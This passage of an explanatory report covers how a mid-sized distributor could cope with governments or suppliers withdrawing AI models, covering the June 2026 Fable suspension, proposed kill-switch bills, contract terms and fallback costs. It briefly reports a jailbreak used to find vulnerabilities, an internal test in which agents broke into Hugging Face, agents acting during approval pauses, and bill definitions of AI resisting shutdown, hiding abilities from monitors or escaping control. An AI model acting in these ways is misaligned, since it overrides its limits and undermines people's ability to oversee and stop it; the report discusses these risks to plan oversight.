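| Model supplier | The model, for some users or for everyone | Usually some for a planned retirement, perhaps none in an emergency | An upgrade, if it chooses its own model and the old one is still available |
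| Government | Whatever the law lets it order | Perhaps none | Nothing |

Calder can't see the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, so it doesn't know how much warning Microsoft would get. A Tableau Server customer has its own contract for the model and can expect notices directly.

### The June 2026 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

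Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

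The government and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, to make Fable find software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, because no supplier can make a model that resists every jailbreak.

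Outsiders can't easily judge this dispute, because the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Most of what they know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted. Anthropic mentioned only in its later account that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, the suspension removed very little danger. The government's best defence is that it had to act before anyone had run those tests, and that a weak suspicion can justify a suspension when the possible harm is large.

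On June 26, the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

Fable came back with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests about writing and fixing code more often. Users see a notice when this happens, and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software with Fable in early June would have had to repeat the tests in July.

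Buying the model from a cloud host did not protect business customers from the shutdown. Anthropic brought back its own platform and apps first and promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible.

The disruption could have been much worse. Fable had been out for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A software vendor that had just switched to Fable could go back to the model it had used the week before. A company would find it harder to replace a model that its assistants had used for a year.

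In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. If Calder's supplier could have checked users' nationality, most of the staff in Germany would have lost the assistant while American colleagues kept it.

OpenAI, which supplies Power BI's model, came under similar pressure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed the release under protest and that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. A supplier may therefore hold back a model without being ordered to.

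### What the shutdown bills would require

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would give the US government an explicit power to stop AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

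The bill also covers companies that operate a system "that incorporates such technology". It could therefore cover Microsoft for Copilot, even though OpenAI trained the model, and an order could go directly to Calder's software vendor. Calder would have no duties because it only uses the assistant. A company that ran an openly available model on its own servers, just for its own staff, would also be outside the bill.

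Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
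- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. The company would have to tell users about the order as far as is practical, but the bill sets no minimum notice before a shutdown. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

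The supplier would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force throughout, so a model could be offline for a week before its supplier had a reply. The supplier could also go to court, but the bill gives no such right to customers like Calder. The bill also has no rule on when an order ends, the same omission Perez found in existing laws.

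The fourth kind of incident is so broad that, read literally, it could include an agent that pursued higher sales when its operator wanted higher profits, although the proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown over that. Yet the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an internal test had led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and that OpenAI had not released the model involved.

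The June suspension would not clearly qualify either, because a jailbreak is not one of the four kinds of incident. But the bill would not prevent the government from using export controls again.

One of the bills introduced in September, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would leave the company in charge of it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill on September 16, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He worried that an open-ended requirement would reach ordinary products such as search engines and tools that check prescriptions.

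*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists two more bills. On September 24, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September 15, would have NIST, the government's standards institute, develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents.

None of these bills was law in early December 2026. Lieu's was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and he wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3. Otherwise someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to push it in the next Congress, because Democrats will hold the House majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that AI bills will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump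 resists measures that could hinder the industry. In September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that relies mainly on voluntary measures.

State rules may also affect Calder. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Oregon's governor has ordered safeguards for the AI that the state buys and told officials to consider a kill switch for certain systems. Vendors that want to sell to the state may then build a kill switch for all their customers.

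### Whether a government should have the power to stop AI

The argument for letting a public authority order a shutdown is that a company earns money while its model runs, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Hugging Face had to stop the break-in itself without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. An authority that could give orders to several companies at once might have acted sooner. Perez wants an emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure level, including at cloud hosts. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

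Critics object that an abrupt shutdown would also stop harmless uses. Gartner's *First Take* warns that an agent built to work with only one supplier's model would break as soon as the government ordered that model offline. A hospital and a plumbing distributor might both lose their assistants because of how someone else used the same model.

The bill partly answers this objection. It lists gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary would only have to consider requiring these measures, and to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Requiring some of them when there is time would help companies like Calder far more than rejecting the bill, because the government has already shown that it can take a model offline without warning the customers who use it.

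### Vendor or chief information officer

A related dispute is over who should be able to shut off an assistant built into other software. IT Brew asks whether it should be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of the customer's technology. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed kill switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates calls a switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Neither position settles whether the vendor or the customer should have control.

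The vendor's best argument is that it can see and repair faults that no single customer can. Only Microsoft, for example, could correct the code that let Copilot summarize confidential emails. Many small customers also have nobody on duty at night.

The CIO, however, knows what the assistant is for. Microsoft can't tell that a boiler listed at a tenth of its price is a mistake rather than a clearance sale, and it doesn't know that Calder closes its quarter on Friday. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in keeping Copilot on. The security specialist Jason Rebholz told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today and that IT teams should focus on the agents they control.

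Many companies may not be ready to shut down an AI agent. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) reports that 35 percent of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent. The article was written by the research firm's head of content marketing and gives no details of the survey. IDC advises companies to build their own shutdown controls before a law requires them.

Dividing control of the assistant between Calder and its vendor, Microsoft, works better than giving it all to either one. The assistant would run only while both allowed it, so each could stop it without asking the other, and neither could cancel the other's stop. This fits a duty Perez proposes, to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it. The drawbacks are more needless interruptions and the risk that each side expects the other to be watching. Calder can reduce the second risk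 by agreeing with Microsoft that Microsoft looks for faults in the software and the model, while Calder looks for wrong prices, recipients and records.

Calder also needs to stop its agent from restarting by itself. The agent keeps its permissions and credentials while the model is withdrawn, so it could start sending old offers as soon as the model returns. The gate that holds the agent's emails should close when the model is withdrawn and stay closed until Calder's two approvers open it.

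### Contract terms

No vendor can promise advance notice of an order that it doesn't expect. It can promise to pass the news on quickly, and to give proper notice of changes it plans itself. Calder would ask for these terms:

| Subject | What Calder wants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement of a model | 90 days' notice, with the old and new models both available for the last 30 | Time to test the new one |
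| Emergency withdrawal | A message to a named contact within an hour, listing the affected features | Staff don't waste a morning looking for a fault at Calder |
| Replacement model | Its name and supplier, and the right to keep the agent off until tests are finished | It may behave differently |
| Data export | Logs, prompts and the agent's instructions in a common file format, even while the assistant is off | Calder can investigate, or move to another product |
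| Data retention | Notice if a new model changes how long anyone keeps Calder's data | Anthropic required 30-day retention for Fable |
| Fees | A refund for days when the assistant is unavailable | Part of the loss returns to the vendor |

A distributor with 1,200 employees probably can't change Microsoft's standard terms, though a smaller vendor may be willing to negotiate. The distributor can still compare Microsoft's terms with this list before deciding how much work to give the agent.

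Calder should also check what it promises its customers. Gartner expects business clients and insurers to ask what happens if a company's AI supplier is shut down. If Calder guarantees a delivery confirmation within ten minutes and only the agent can meet that deadline, withdrawal of the model would put Calder in breach of its contracts.

### A second model and a way to work without one

Gartner mainly advises companies not to tie an agent to one supplier. The agent's requests go through a checkpoint that the company controls, where staff can redirect them to another model, including an open one on the company's own servers. Calder can't do this for Copilot in Power BI, but it could choose a product that allows it for the email agent.

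An older model from the same supplier is the cheapest backup, and it would have been enough in June, when the order covered only two of Anthropic's models. It wouldn't help if an order covered all of the supplier's models. A model from a second supplier would still work in that case, but it wouldn't help if both models ran on the same cloud host and the host failed. For Calder's German branches, a model from outside the United States would also reduce the risk from American export controls.

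A backup model needs the same tests as the original, because Khan found that agents acted during an approval pause far more often with some models than with others. Calder should run its stop test on the backup every quarter, and the software should never change models without notifying the supervisor.

The sales dashboard should stay useful without its assistant. The content owner can ask staff which questions they put to Copilot most often and build ordinary charts that show the answers. She should then turn Copilot off for a test account and check that everything else on the dashboard still works. The inventory of assistants should also list the model and supplier behind each one, so that the tenant administrator can quickly see which assistants a withdrawal affects.

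People need practice too, because they can lose a skill if they only approve the agent's work. Account managers should spend two hours each quarter writing offers themselves, using a template and the current price list.

### One week without the model

Suppose a government order takes the model offline on a Monday morning, a year after Calder launched its agent. Copilot uses the same model, so both assistants fail. The model returns the following Monday.

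The tenant administrator first confirms that the fault is the supplier's, then closes the gate and cancels anything the agent has already passed to the mail service. The supervisor looks for half-finished record changes. When the model is available again, the two approvers check which version it is and go through their usual restart checks.

We can estimate the cost by assuming that staff time costs $40 an hour and that staff normally ask Copilot 120 questions a day. Each day, the agent writes 340 routine notes and delivery confirmations, as well as 50 discount offers. Each discount offer earns Calder an average of $60.

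- **No fallback:** Each question takes 20 minutes to answer by hand, and each note or confirmation takes six. Nobody has time to write offers.
- **Manual fallback:** Ordinary charts answer three-quarters of the questions in two minutes each. Templates cut each note or confirmation to three minutes. Account managers write 30 offers a day, at ten minutes each.
- **Second model:** Staff work by hand on Monday while the administrator repeats the tests. From Tuesday the agent runs on the second model, but Copilot stays off all week.

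| Cost | No fallback | Manual fallback | Manual fallback and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard questions | $8,000 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Notes and confirmations | $6,800 | $3,400 | $680 |
| Discount offers | $15,000 | $7,000 | $1,400 |
| Total for the week | $29,800 | $13,000 | $4,680 |
| Preparation each year | None | $8,000 | $32,000 |

The $8,000 pays for quarterly practice by 20 account managers and for 40 hours of work on charts and templates. The second model adds $24,000 a year for fees, connections and testing.

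The manual fallback saves $16,800 in a week-long outage, so it pays for itself if Calder expects one about every two years. The second model saves only another $8,320, so Calder would need almost three week-long outages a year to justify it. In an outage as long as June's, which covered 12 full weekdays, it would save $22,880, slightly less than its annual cost. Gartner's advice makes more sense for a company whose agents do ten times as much work. If the second model cost that company the same, one week-long outage every three or four years would be enough to justify it.

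The lost offers are the least certain figure. If half of those customers would have bought from Calder later anyway, the manual fallback saves $12,300 instead of $16,800. Nobody knows how often such outages will happen, since June 2026 is the only comparable case so far.

Calder would also use the manual fallback whenever it stopped the agent itself. If templates and practised staff halved the $2,000 cost of a stop on an ordinary day, the threshold for stopping would fall from 4 to 2 percent, so an account manager could justifiably stop the agent on a weaker suspicion.
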